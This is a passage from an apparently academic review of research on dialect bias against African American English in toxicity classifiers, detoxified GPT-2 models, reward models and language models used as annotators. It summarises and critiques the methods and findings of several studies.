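| Unfiltered | Perspective: at least one of 25 continuations toxic | 72% | 59% |
| Filtered | Perspective: at least one of 25 continuations toxic | 22% | 14% |
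| Unfiltered | People: average toxicity, from 0 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered | People: average toxicity, from 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective's scores suggest that both models write more toxic text after AAE prompts, but the human ratings show no such gap. The human sample had only 100 texts per cell, so it could have missed a real difference of several percentage points. The measures also differ, since Perspective's depends on the worst of 25 continuations and the human one is an average.

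Unlike the primed workers in the 2019 annotation experiment, the raters had not read anything about AAE. People without such information tended to rate AAE as more offensive, so the absence of a gap here is more convincing. Welbl and colleagues add that they do not consider it safe for a language model to use reclaimed slurs, even if people in the targeted group can, because a model has no identity.

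### Steering GPT-2 away from toxicity

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, examined what happens when toxicity labels steer the output. They applied four methods to a medium-sized version of GPT-2:

- Further training (DAPT) continues the model's training on harmless comments, so that it forgets toxic language.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier that reads the model's internal activity. While the model generates text, PPLM repeatedly adjusts that activity in the direction that lowers the predicted toxicity.
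- GeDi combines GPT-2's probabilities for the next word with those of a smaller model trained on harmless comments.
- Filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

All four relied on Civil Comments, the public dataset of online comments that Borkan and colleagues had used to test Perspective. The team removed comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had labeled toxic. This excluded many disputed labels, but a harmless comment that most annotators misread would have stayed in the data as toxic.

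The first test measured *perplexity*, which shows how badly a model predicts a text that somebody else wrote:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, the same as for a random choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Successful detoxification should raise the perplexity of toxic text and leave the perplexity of harmless text unchanged.

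The team measured perplexity on Groenwold and colleagues' matched tweets, each of which has an AAE and a white-aligned version, and on 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". After detoxification, perplexity rose substantially on toxic tweets, as intended. It also rose on harmless tweets, and the increase was larger for those in AAE or with identity words than for those in white-aligned English. With PPLM, perplexity grew by a factor of 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

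The gap widened as the team made the steering stronger. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on white-aligned ones without detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with strong GeDi steering. On a logarithmic scale, the gap grew from about 1.1 to 6.0, an increase that looks less extreme but is still very large. The strong setting is also atypical. At GeDi's default strength, perplexities were almost infinite, so the team used a hundredth of that strength in their main comparison of methods.

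The choice of test tweets may have made the harm look smaller than it was. Perspective classified the tweets as harmless or toxic, so it probably put some ordinary AAE tweets in the toxic set.

For the second test, the models continued the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 white-aligned ones. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2 on toxicity, fluency, style and relevance to the topic. All the methods reduced toxicity, but they usually lowered quality too, especially after AAE prompts. Crowdworkers chose GeDi's continuation as the more relevant one half as often for AAE prompts as for white-aligned ones. GeDi continued one AAE tweet, about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

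Comparing each method with the original GPT-2 on the same prompt is a good design because GPT-2's existing weakness in AAE cannot explain the extra loss. But the sample is small. Each comparison used one randomly chosen method, so some methods may have been tested on only about a dozen AAE prompts. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with the dialect may also have struggled to judge whether a continuation suited it.

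### Were biased labels responsible?

Xu and colleagues give two reasons for the damage. Annotators misjudge AAE as toxic, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for those minorities appear disproportionately often in toxic examples. Steering a generator away from text labeled toxic therefore also steers it away from the dialect and the identity words.

For identity words, a separate experiment supports this explanation. Dixon and colleagues reduced a classifier's errors by adding harmless examples that contained such words. The argument for AAE is weaker, because the evidence that annotators misread the dialect comes from tweets, while Civil Comments consists of comments on news sites, which probably contain little AAE. Even if every label were correct, a model trained further on such comments could get worse at AAE because the comments contain so little of the dialect.

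The team acknowledge that some of the loss comes from training on comments and testing on tweets. This change affects both dialects, but AAE tweets are probably further from news comments than white-aligned tweets are. Training GPT-2 further on a random selection of comments, both toxic and harmless, would show how much of the damage comes from the change of text alone. Testing the role of the labels would have required repeating the experiment on the same comments with corrected labels, which the team did not do. Zhou and colleagues changed labels, but only to train a classifier.

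The filtering experiment by Welbl and colleagues removes one of these doubts. Their filtered and unfiltered models were both trained on C4, a large collection of web text, so a change in the kind of training text cannot explain the difference between them. They report *loss*, the logarithm of perplexity. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned ones, so its perplexity was already about twice as high on AAE. Filtering by Perspective's scores raised the loss on both, but more on AAE.

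The strictest filter left only 22% of the documents. AAE made up 0.07% of the documents in C4, and a model trained on less data may get worse at rare dialects first. Comparing the filtered model with one trained on a random 22% of the documents would separate the effect of Perspective's scores from that of the smaller dataset. Even if the comparison showed a clear effect of the scores, it wouldn't show whether they were wrong because of Perspective's annotators or its choice of comments.

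Loss can also hide damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that filtering a model's finished output can raise the loss per token by only a limited amount:

largest possible increase = −ln(*a*) ÷ *n*

Here *a* is the smallest share of texts that the filter accepts, and *n* is the length of a text in tokens. A filter that rejected 99% of 100-token texts about actresses would raise the loss on such texts by at most 0.05, which few developers would notice. A large gap in loss between dialects is a warning sign, but a model with a small gap may still treat them unequally.

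Filtered training data remained a problem after GPT-2. Deas and colleagues, cited by Haq and Saldías, found that AAE appears in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and that automated quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) tested nine more recent models that had not yet been trained on human preferences. All nine predicted AAE versions of reasoning problems less well than standard English versions, with an average gap in loss of 0.56. Toxicity labels cannot be the only reason for such gaps, since a model will also predict a dialect poorly if its training data contains little of it.

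### How reward models work

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. To train one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and annotators choose the better answer in each pair. Most reward models assume that the difference between two scores determines how likely annotators are to choose one answer over the other:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

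This is the same curve as in the Rasch model that Davani and colleagues used for hate labels. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

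If annotators choose a standard English answer over an equally good AAE answer 60% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices scores the standard English answer 0.41 higher. A language model that only maximises the score would write standard English every time, so reinforcement learning can amplify a mild preference among annotators. In practice, developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point, which weakens the effect.

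### Scores for answers in AAE

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models for bias against AAE. They used RewardBench, a standard test that gives a better and a worse answer to each prompt. They removed programming tasks, which translation would have broken, leaving 1,843 items. A program then rewrote the prompts and answers in AAE using ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules. AAE speakers had validated the rules in earlier studies. They rated text translated with the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

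A reward model is accurate on an item if it gives the better answer the higher score. The models' accuracy ranged from 70% to 89% on the original texts and was 4 percentage points lower on average on the AAE versions. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

Some errors favoured answering and others favoured refusing. When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one model scored an answer that revealed the number above a refusal, although it had scored the refusal higher in standard English. Another model favoured a sympathetic answer when the original prompt asked where to have a sick dog put down, but favoured a refusal when the prompt was in AAE. The PIN error was not typical of the first model, whose overall accuracy fell by only about one point.

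The team also compared the scores of matching texts in the two dialects. The table gives the effect size, which is the average score difference relative to how much the differences vary. Positive numbers mean standard English scored higher.

| Comparison | Lowest of the 17 models | Highest of the 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench texts and their machine translations | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Pairs of texts written by people | −0.65 | 0.34 |
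| Answers to standard English prompts | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Answers to AAE prompts | 0.34 | 0.85 |

On the machine-translated texts, every model scored standard English higher. On 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets from Groenwold and colleagues' dataset, six models scored standard English significantly higher and nine scored AAE significantly higher. Mire and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the human-written texts, which are unlike what reward models normally score because most are tweets and none came with a prompt.

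The translations are at least as likely a reason for the lower scores. One translated answer asks a user to "uploat" blood test results. The spelling follows a pronunciation rule but looks like a typo, so a reward model could score the answer lower without any bias against AAE. The team recommends collecting answers that AAE speakers have written to ordinary chatbot prompts, which would settle the question.

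The last two rows of the table show that the dialect of the prompt made little difference. The reward models scored standard English answers higher even when the prompt was in AAE, so using their scores to train a chatbot would push it towards answering everyone in standard English. This is consistent with how current models behave, including those in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. But all the AAE answers in this test came from the program, so the same doubt about the translations applies.

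The accuracy results are weak evidence of whether annotators were biased. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the preference datasets they examined, and suggest that this partly explains the drop in accuracy. A reward model may be less accurate on AAE because annotators rarely had AAE to judge, which would be sampling bias. The accuracy test is also valid only if the better answer stays better after translation.

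### From scores to a chatbot's behaviour

Elle tested ten newer reward models by changing only the dialect of the question and keeping the answer the same. Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores. On average, answers to programming problems scored higher when the question was in standard English, while answers to logic and planning problems scored higher when it was in AAE. All the effects were small, at most 0.25 on the scale used in the table.

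This does not contradict Mire and colleagues, who mostly compared answers in different dialects. It may also matter less for training, because common training methods compare answers to the same prompt. If a reward model adds the same amount to the score of every answer to an AAE question, the addition does not affect what the language model learns.

Elle also found signs that the bias does not come from preference labels alone. Two reward models from the research institute Ai2 were built on different versions of the same Llama model. The one built on the base version scored answers to standard English questions higher on average, while the one built on the version already trained to follow instructions scored answers to AAE questions higher. If both were trained on the same preference data, the labels cannot explain the reversal.

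None of these studies used the reward models to train a chatbot. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, but they studied stated race and gender, not dialect. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as Black or white, or as female or male, and kept the pairs for which this difference should not affect the answer. Skywork, a widely available reward model, gave the identical answer a higher score after the "white" prompt in 69.0% of comparisons, by 0.243 points on average.

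Most of that difference is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it would not affect training. But answers written for the "white" prompt gained 0.331 points from it, while those written for the "Black" prompt gained only 0.153. Half the difference between these figures, about 0.09, is a bonus for answers that match the race in the prompt. This bonus can affect training because it varies between answers to the same prompt.

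The team then trained a small Qwen model against Skywork for 1,000 steps. They had first fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mentioned people, so it started out treating the groups alike but was not very helpful. Training against Skywork made it more helpful, but also widened the differences by race and gender in its answers to yes-or-no questions about decisions such as approving a loan. It also lowered the model's scores for equal treatment in open-ended answers, but those scores came from three other language models whose ratings agreed only somewhat more than chance would predict.

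Four modified training methods slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. The most successful one on open-ended answers compared two sets of answers under the same prompt. One set was written for that prompt, and the other was written for the other group's prompt and then had its words for race or gender swapped, such as "Black" for "white" or "she" for "he". Any fixed bonus for one group then applies to both sets and cancels out. A similar method for dialect would be much harder because it would need a reliable translation of every answer into AAE and back.

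*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models favour sentences that contradict stereotypes about race and religion, but favour stereotypical sentences about gender and occupation. These tests use text about groups, so a model that does well on race could still be biased when it scores answers written in AAE.

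## Language models as annotators

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models for labelling that they used to pay crowdworkers to do. A typical prompt contains an instruction, the permitted answers and the text to label, and a short program reads the label from the model's reply. The annotation is called *zero-shot* when the prompt includes no labelled examples.

Labeling text with a language model is fast and cheap. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, spent $54 to label 5,217 texts with GPT-4o under several versions of a prompt. But the model's reply is not always usable. When Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Personified*, used a small Llama 3 model to label posts as hateful or not, they had to discard its replies to 1,971 of about 11,000 posts. GPT-3.5 gave usable replies to almost all the English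 posts in its prompts, but they had to discard 222 of its 500 replies to Arabic posts. Labels can also change from one run to the next, because most models generate text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero a model nearly always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

A platform can use a language model's labels to train a small classifier, since running a large model on every post would cost too much. A social scientist can use them to measure, for example, how much toxic speech two online communities contain. In both cases, a bias in the model matters more than the same bias in one crowdworker. Crowdworkers make different mistakes, and a vote cancels some of them. A single model tends to repeat its mistake wherever the same cue appears, so having it label each post five times won't help much.

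### Changing the writer's name or dialect

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the largest test of racial bias in labels produced by language models. It covers 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, queried between January and March 2026. One experiment varied the writer's first name and the other the dialect.

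For the names experiment, Törnberg wrote 211 self-introductions like "Hi, I'm ___. I enjoy quiet moments at home." Each appeared with a white name and a Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arab one. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person introduced, such as whether they were aggressive, intelligent or hireable, and returned about 4 million usable answers. None of the questions was about toxicity or hate speech.

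The dialect experiment used 35 pairs of texts, each with a version in standard English and a version in African American English (AAE). Fifteen pairs were self-introductions, and the models answered 14 of the same questions about them. The other 20 were short messages expressing frustration or confrontation, and the models judged whether these were toxic and whether they were angry. The experiment produced 144,402 usable answers.

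Eighteen of the 19 models labeled the AAE messages toxic more often than the standard English ones. The average gap was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 models rated the AAE messages as angrier, by 15.3 points on average. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for four questions that appeared in both experiments, and the number of models for which the gap was statistically significant.

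| Question | AAE minus standard English | Significant in | Black names minus white names | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 models | −0.9 | 1 model |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 models | −2.0 | 1 model |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 14 models | +3.1 | 0 models |
| Self-disciplined | −14.8 | 9 models | −6.0 | 7 models |

Törnberg does not report how many of the toxicity gaps were significant. Across all 16 questions in the dialect experiment, 121 of 304 gaps were significant. The questions with published counts (the four in the table, anger and intelligence) account for 81 of these. The other ten questions, including toxicity, share the remaining 40, an average of four models per question. So the evidence for the direction of the toxicity gap, on which 18 models agree, is much stronger than the evidence for a gap in any single model.

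Most name effects were small. Only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were significant, 30 of them for Black names. The paper's summary highlights that 18 of 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average gap was 1.2 points and only one model's gap was significant. The published totals imply about 750 pairs per comparison, too few to reliably detect a gap of one or two points, so a nonsignificant result does not rule out a small bias.

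Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all given the same names, and any oddity in the list could skew every model's results in the same direction. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest age as much as race. The white names include Karen, which many Americans use as an insult for an entitled woman, and the Arab names include Rajesh, which is Indian.

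As in the advice tests by Tonneau and colleagues, the results depend on which cue signals race. Every model rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable, but writers of AAE as less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models not to discriminate against Black-sounding names in hiring, because this is easy to test for, and have overcorrected.

### Twenty pairs of messages

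The dialect experiment collected many answers, but its toxicity result depends on only 20 pairs of messages. A gap of 9.1 points is equivalent to about two of the 20 changing from harmless to toxic. Repeating a message to the same model shows how stable its answer is, but not whether the gap would hold for other messages. The messages are also more hostile than most everyday posts. A model might treat a friendly greeting the same way in both dialects and still judge a complaint more harshly in AAE.

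No person labelled the messages, so the experiment shows that the labels depend on dialect but not which of the two labels is wrong. A model might overrate the hostility of the AAE version or underrate that of the standard version. Knowing which error occurred is necessary for correcting the labels, but not for detecting unequal treatment.

Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying nine features to the standard texts, including habitual "be", "ain't", double negatives and "-in'" for "-ing". The features came from linguists' descriptions, but Törnberg does not mention asking AAE speakers whether the results sounded natural. Some of the penalty may therefore be for odd writing, as with the translated answers that Mire and colleagues used to test reward models. This doubt is most serious for the largest gap, the 77 points on professionalism. Törnberg argues that there is no linguistic basis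 for judging AAE less professional. That is right about the dialect's grammar, but many people use "professional tone" to mean formal standard English, and a model's ratings could reflect that convention. A third version of each text in informal white-aligned English would have shown how much of the gap was due to formality.

The models also labelled the texts in batches of ten that usually mixed the two dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* found wider gaps when a model was given both dialect versions of a text together, so labelling one text at a time might produce smaller gaps than Törnberg's.

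About 5% of the answers in the dialect experiment were missing, more than two-thirds of them from three Gemini models. Törnberg attributes these models' missing answers to refusals on questions about negative attributes. If the refusals were spread evenly over the seven least flattering questions, including toxicity, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered them less than half the time. Törnberg found no sign that any model refused more often for one dialect, so the missing answers probably do not cause the gap between dialects, but the toxicity figures for these models may be based on little data.

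Both experiments used American cues, and the names came from voter records in six southern states. The results may not carry over to other cues, such as Caribbean English or British names. The newest models tested were released in 2025, and there seems to be no similar test of models released in 2026.

### An earlier study with real AAE

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, had already found that 12 older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, reacted strongly to dialect. They adapted the *matched guise* technique from linguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Instead of recordings, they used pairs of texts, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and its standard English equivalent, and compared how strongly each model associated various adjectives with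 the two writers.

They translated AAE texts into standard English, whereas Törnberg did the reverse, so artificial AAE is less of a worry. They also compared unrelated texts in the two dialects, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things. The results were similar.

The adjectives came from a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. Three of the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 most associated with AAE ("ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid") were also among the five that Americans most associated with African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Other strong associations included "rude" and "aggressive". GPT-4's strongest associations were all positive when the team asked it directly about African Americans, but all negative for AAE. This kind of contrast was widest in models trained on human feedback, and Törnberg later found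 a similar contrast between names and dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the models responded the same way to any departure from standard English. They repeated the tests with Appalachian English and with texts containing random noise, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could adequately explain the results. Each of eight features, including "finna" and habitual "be", was enough to evoke the stereotypes, and texts with more features evoked them more strongly. This makes it less likely that the gaps Törnberg found come only from informality or awkward spelling, though the two studies tested different models.

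The 2024 tests covered character, jobs and criminal trials. The models were less likely to associate AAE speakers with any job, and least likely to associate them with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist. A model that links a dialect with rudeness and aggression might well label posts in that dialect as toxic, but this study measured only the associations.

### Telling the model who it is

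In *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept the text the same and varied the role, or *persona*, they assigned to the model. They told the model that it was, for example, a Black annotator or one who was not Black, and asked it to label the text as hateful or not. This method tests how much a label depends on the persona. It can miss bias against African American English (AAE), because a model's labels could be biased in the same way under every persona.

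The team used 3,003 tweets it had collected with terms from Hatebase, and 998 YouTube and Reddit comments from an existing dataset, ETHOS. Three graduate students had labelled the tweets. The table shows how often the two personas gave different labels, and how often each matched the students' labels.

| Model | Different labels, tweets | Different labels, comments | Matched students as "Black", tweets | Matched students as "not Black", tweets |
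|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.9% | 5.7% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.2% | 2.6% | 71.8% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.6% | 3.3% | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 8.4% | 7.8% | 72.8% | 73.1% |

Das and colleagues report neither the temperature nor any comparison between repeated runs of the same prompt, so some of the differences may be random. If a model departed from its usual label by chance 3.2% of the time, two runs of an identical prompt would disagree on 6.2% of the texts, which matches the figure for GPT-4o.

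The last two columns suggest that chance is not the whole explanation. There were only two possible labels, so whenever GPT-4o's personas disagreed, exactly one of them matched the students. The published percentages imply that the "Black" persona did so on about 120 of the 185 disputed tweets and the "not Black" persona on about 65. Chance would very rarely produce such an uneven split. But with Llama 3.1, the "not Black" persona matched the students more often, on about 160 of 229 disputed tweets. The word "Black" therefore did not shift both models' labels in the same direction relative to the students' labels.

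The paper describes these differences as annotator bias, but a user who assigns a role presumably wants it to have some effect. The study would need labels from actual Black annotators to show whether the effect was realistic. Its tweets are also a poor test of anti-Black speech, since their most frequent terms were an insult to disabled people and "trailer trash".

In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) had two small language models, Mistral and Qwen, label the 571 posts from *Annotators with Attitudes*, many of which are anti-Black or written in African American English. They ran the models 1,000 times with different personas, such as a retiree near Auckland who holds barbecues, and 1,000 times with no persona as a control. Agreement with the human majority varied significantly more across the runs with personas, and when the team repeated selected personas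 30 times each, their ranking hardly changed. So personas can have consistent effects beyond random variation, but they did not reliably improve the labels. Mistral generally matched people better without a persona, and Qwen did slightly better with one.

Adding words to a prompt might change a model's label even if they do not describe a social group. To control for this, Schäfer and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude an annotator's gender, race, age, occupation and education in some prompts, and placebo details (a zodiac sign, a house number and a favourite colour) in others. They report notable effects of gender, race and age on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, which they say previous studies had not found.

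The wording of the role also affects the labels. When Masud and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to suppose it was a Black person, it called 64% of 500 posts hateful, compared with 56% when it was told to suppose it was white. Human annotators had labelled about 45% hateful. In another version, the prompt stated that a Black or white person had already judged the post not hateful. GPT-3.5 then called fewer posts hateful when the prompt named a Black person (51%) than when it named a white person (57%). A second model, FlanT5-XXL, gave nearly equal rates for the two groups in the first version (23% and 24%). In the second, it called only about 1% of the posts hateful for either group, apparently because it copied the judgement in the prompt and ignored the post.

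### Personas compared with people

If personas worked well, a developer who lacked Black or AAE-speaking annotators could describe one in a prompt instead. Giorgi and colleagues tested this on the about 136,000 human labels in which they had measured differences between groups of annotators. For each label, they gave a language model the characteristics of the person who had assigned it and asked the model to label the same post.

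They then examined 1,950 combinations of an annotator's trait and the group a post targeted, such as Christian annotators and posts about bisexual people. Human annotators with the trait labelled the posts significantly differently from those without it in 900 combinations (46%). The same was true of the doubles in 65 combinations (3%), so the personas lost most of the variety in the human labels.

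The few differences that remained often did not match those among the human annotators. In 36 combinations, both the people and their doubles showed a significant difference. Across these, the direction and strength of the model's differences had almost no correlation with those of the human differences (−0.105). The model was somewhat better at reproducing how often a group disagreed with others (a correlation of 0.49). In one case, doubles of Christian annotators consistently rated hate against bisexual people as milder than other doubles did.

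These figures come from Solar, an open model with about 10 billion parameters. Giorgi and colleagues chose it partly because personas affected its labels more than those of three other small models, so the others would probably have shown even less variety. Personas also had less effect when the prompts were simpler and included fewer traits. A larger or newer model might imitate people better, but nothing in the study suggests that it would. A more basic problem for AAE is that the dataset records annotators' race but not whether they speak AAE, so it can't show whether a model playing an AAE speaker would understand "his ass" the way a speaker does.

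Persona tests have spread to other languages. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models, most of them at least a year old, on 5,000 Bangla comments, half of them hateful. The models chose among six labels under personas that varied by gender, religion and occupation, but not race. Changing the persona from "female" to "not female" changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's label for 21.7% of comments, and changing it from "journalist" to "not journalist" did so for 31.5%. For Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, the figures were 0.9% and 1.5%.

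Hasan and colleagues treat a change of label as evidence of bias and an unchanged label as evidence that a model is unbiased, so a model can pass their test with labels that are consistent but poor. In their results, the smallest Llama model changed its label for only 0.6% of comments when the gender changed, the lowest rate of all, but its agreement with the human labels was barely above chance (0.04).

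A high rate of changed labels does not always mean that a model is reacting to identity. The smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash changed between 11% and 14% of its labels for all 11 pairs of personas, from Muslims to video bloggers. Such similar rates look more like general instability than prejudice about particular groups. Llama 3.3 changed between 2% and 4% of its labels for most pairs but 9% for politicians, which is easier to read as a response to the role itself. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect on some models. A benchmark of personas therefore needs repeated runs and reworded prompts as a baseline, whether it is in Bangla or English.

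### Whose judgements the labels match

Most people who use a language model for labelling give it no persona, so it matters whose judgements the model matches by default. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human annotators on four datasets and found no substantial disagreement along demographic lines. The choice of model, the prompt and the amount of disagreement among the annotators predicted how closely models matched them far better than demographics did. However, Schäfer and colleagues cite research in which most models matched the judgements of white participants better than those of Black or Asian participants.

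Even if Brown and colleagues are right, their finding is compatible with Törnberg's, because they compared annotators on the same texts, while Törnberg changed the dialect of the text. Black and white annotators rated AAE posts much alike in *Annotators with Attitudes*, so a model could match both groups equally well and still rate AAE as more toxic than people who speak it would. Agreement with annotators of each race is therefore a reasonable check on how a model treats speech about groups, but a poor check on how it treats dialect.

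### From a model's labels to a classifier

No published experiment seems to have trained a hate speech classifier on a language model's labels and then measured its errors on AAE, so we don't know whether such a classifier inherits the model's bias. Törnberg's conclusion that the labels can carry bias into datasets follows directly from the results, but Törnberg did not train a model on those labels. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, warns that labels from language models contain systematic biases and recommends checking them for false positives and false negatives before use.

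A classifier trained on a language model's labels will probably inherit the model's bias. Zhou and colleagues reduced a classifier's false positives on AAE by changing some toxic labels to harmless, so changing harmless labels to toxic should increase false positives. The size of the effect is harder to predict. A small classifier might barely reproduce a nine-point gap in the labels if its training data contained little AAE, or might exaggerate it if words like "finna" were among the easiest cues to learn.

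Researchers could settle this fairly cheaply by having a language model and a group of AAE speakers label the same tweets, training one classifier on each set of labels, and comparing the two on tweets that other AAE speakers had labelled. Crowdworkers also misjudge AAE, so a third classifier trained on their labels would help developers decide whether to use crowdworkers or a model. None of the studies of dialect or personas compares how badly the two misjudge AAE.

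Bias in a language model's annotations can distort research measurements directly, even if no classifier is trained on them. Suppose that 10% of the posts in each of two online communities are toxic, and that AAE posts make up half of one community's posts and a tenth of the other's. If the model adds 9.1 percentage points to the toxic share of AAE posts, as in Törnberg's average, a researcher would measure 14.6% in the first community and 10.9% in the second, and might try to explain a difference that does not exist.

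The usual safeguard is to compare the model's labels with human ones on a small sample. In a sample of 200 posts, if 5% (ten of them) are in AAE, a gap of that size would add about one error, which is easy to miss. If the people who labelled the sample misread AAE in the same way, the comparison would not show even that error. Finding the problem requires a sample with many more AAE posts than random selection would give, labelled by people who speak the dialect.

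## Why labelling received less attention than model outputs

Törnberg tested language models as annotators because most earlier research on their bias had examined generated text or a single classification task, leaving the question of whether bias affects the models' labels "largely unexplored". Researchers have made similar complaints about labelling since 2019, but their papers describe different gaps rather than one long-standing gap. Other researchers had already begun to fill some of them.

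### What researchers said was missing

In 2019 Sap and colleagues wrote that past work on bias in hate speech datasets had focused "exclusively" on explicit mentions of identity, such as "woman" or "queer". Their criticism was that researchers had tested speech about groups and overlooked dialect. It had little to do with whether bias comes from labels or from some other stage.

Davani and colleagues came closer to that question in 2021, when they called the impact of annotators' own biases on training data and models "largely unknown". They contrasted this with the stereotypes that language models learn from raw text, which many studies had documented. In 2024, Das and colleagues called annotator bias "underexplored", but they were discussing its effect on language models that detect hate speech. That year, Masud and colleagues cited more than a dozen works on human annotation and its biases,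 and described the analysis of bias in hate speech as "an active area of research".

### Studies of human annotators from 2016 to 2020

Waseem (2016) compared labels from feminist and anti-racism activists with labels from crowdworkers. The two groups disagreed systematically, and classifiers trained on the activists' labels scored higher. The activists may have been better at recognising racism and sexism. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that they also agreed with one another more than the crowdworkers did. Consistent labels are easier for a classifier to predict, whether or not they are right, so this agreement could also explain the higher scores.

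Other researchers soon compared male and female annotators, and crowdworkers across 50 countries. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) also lists research findings that gender, ethnicity, racial attitudes, empathy and belief in free speech may all affect how people perceive hate speech. So when Davani and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers already knew that prejudice affects what people call hate speech, but they knew much less about how this affects a dataset and the classifier trained on it.

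Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics*, had tested that second step for traits other than prejudice. They used 115,864 Wikipedia comments, which 4,053 crowdworkers had labelled as personal attacks or not. For 2,190 of these workers, the data included gender, age group, education and whether English was their first language.

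For each trait, the team divided the annotators into two groups and kept only comments that at least six annotators from each group had labelled. They then made three versions of the dataset with the same comments. One used labels from six members of the first group, another used labels from six members of the second, and the third used labels from three members of each. They trained 20 classifiers on each version, drawing annotators at random each time. The table shows the average F1 score on test comments labelled by both groups.

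| Trait | Classifiers trained on labels from one group | Trained on labels from the other group | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men: 0.829 | Women: 0.838 | 0.848 |
| First language | English: 0.816 | Other: 0.764 | 0.772 |
| Age | Under 30: 0.863 | Over 30: 0.883 | 0.879 |
| Education | Up to high school: 0.873 | Beyond high school: 0.839 | 0.850 |

The difference for gender was not significant, but the other three differences were, and the largest was for first language. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels caught more attacks than those trained on non-native speakers' labels, with about as many false alarms. They also did better when the test labels came from non-native speakers (0.818 compared with 0.786). Al Kuwatly and colleagues conclude that native speakers are generally better at identifying personal attacks. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*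 (2021) reports that native speakers rated 5.1% more comments as toxic, which is consistent with non-native speakers missing some attacks.

The typical error with African American English (AAE) is the opposite, seeing an insult where there is none, so these results do not predict how non-native speakers would judge the dialect. But the experiment changed only the annotators and measured the effect on the classifier, which Sap and colleagues had not done. It could not test the effect of the annotators' race, because the Wikipedia data did not record it.

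*Investigating Annotator Bias with a Graph-Based Approach* (Wich, Al Kuwatly and Groh, 2020), from the same workshop, presented a method for finding groups of annotators who label alike. The method needs no information about the annotators' backgrounds, so it also cannot explain what the members of a group have in common.

### What the surveys counted

The best evidence that labelling was neglected comes from *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology available by May 2020. Nearly all of them focused on a system's predictions as the potential source of bias. Many also looked at datasets, for example by counting gendered pronouns. Only a few examined choices such as task definitions and annotation guidelines. The survey's example of such work in hate speech research is the 2019 priming experiment.

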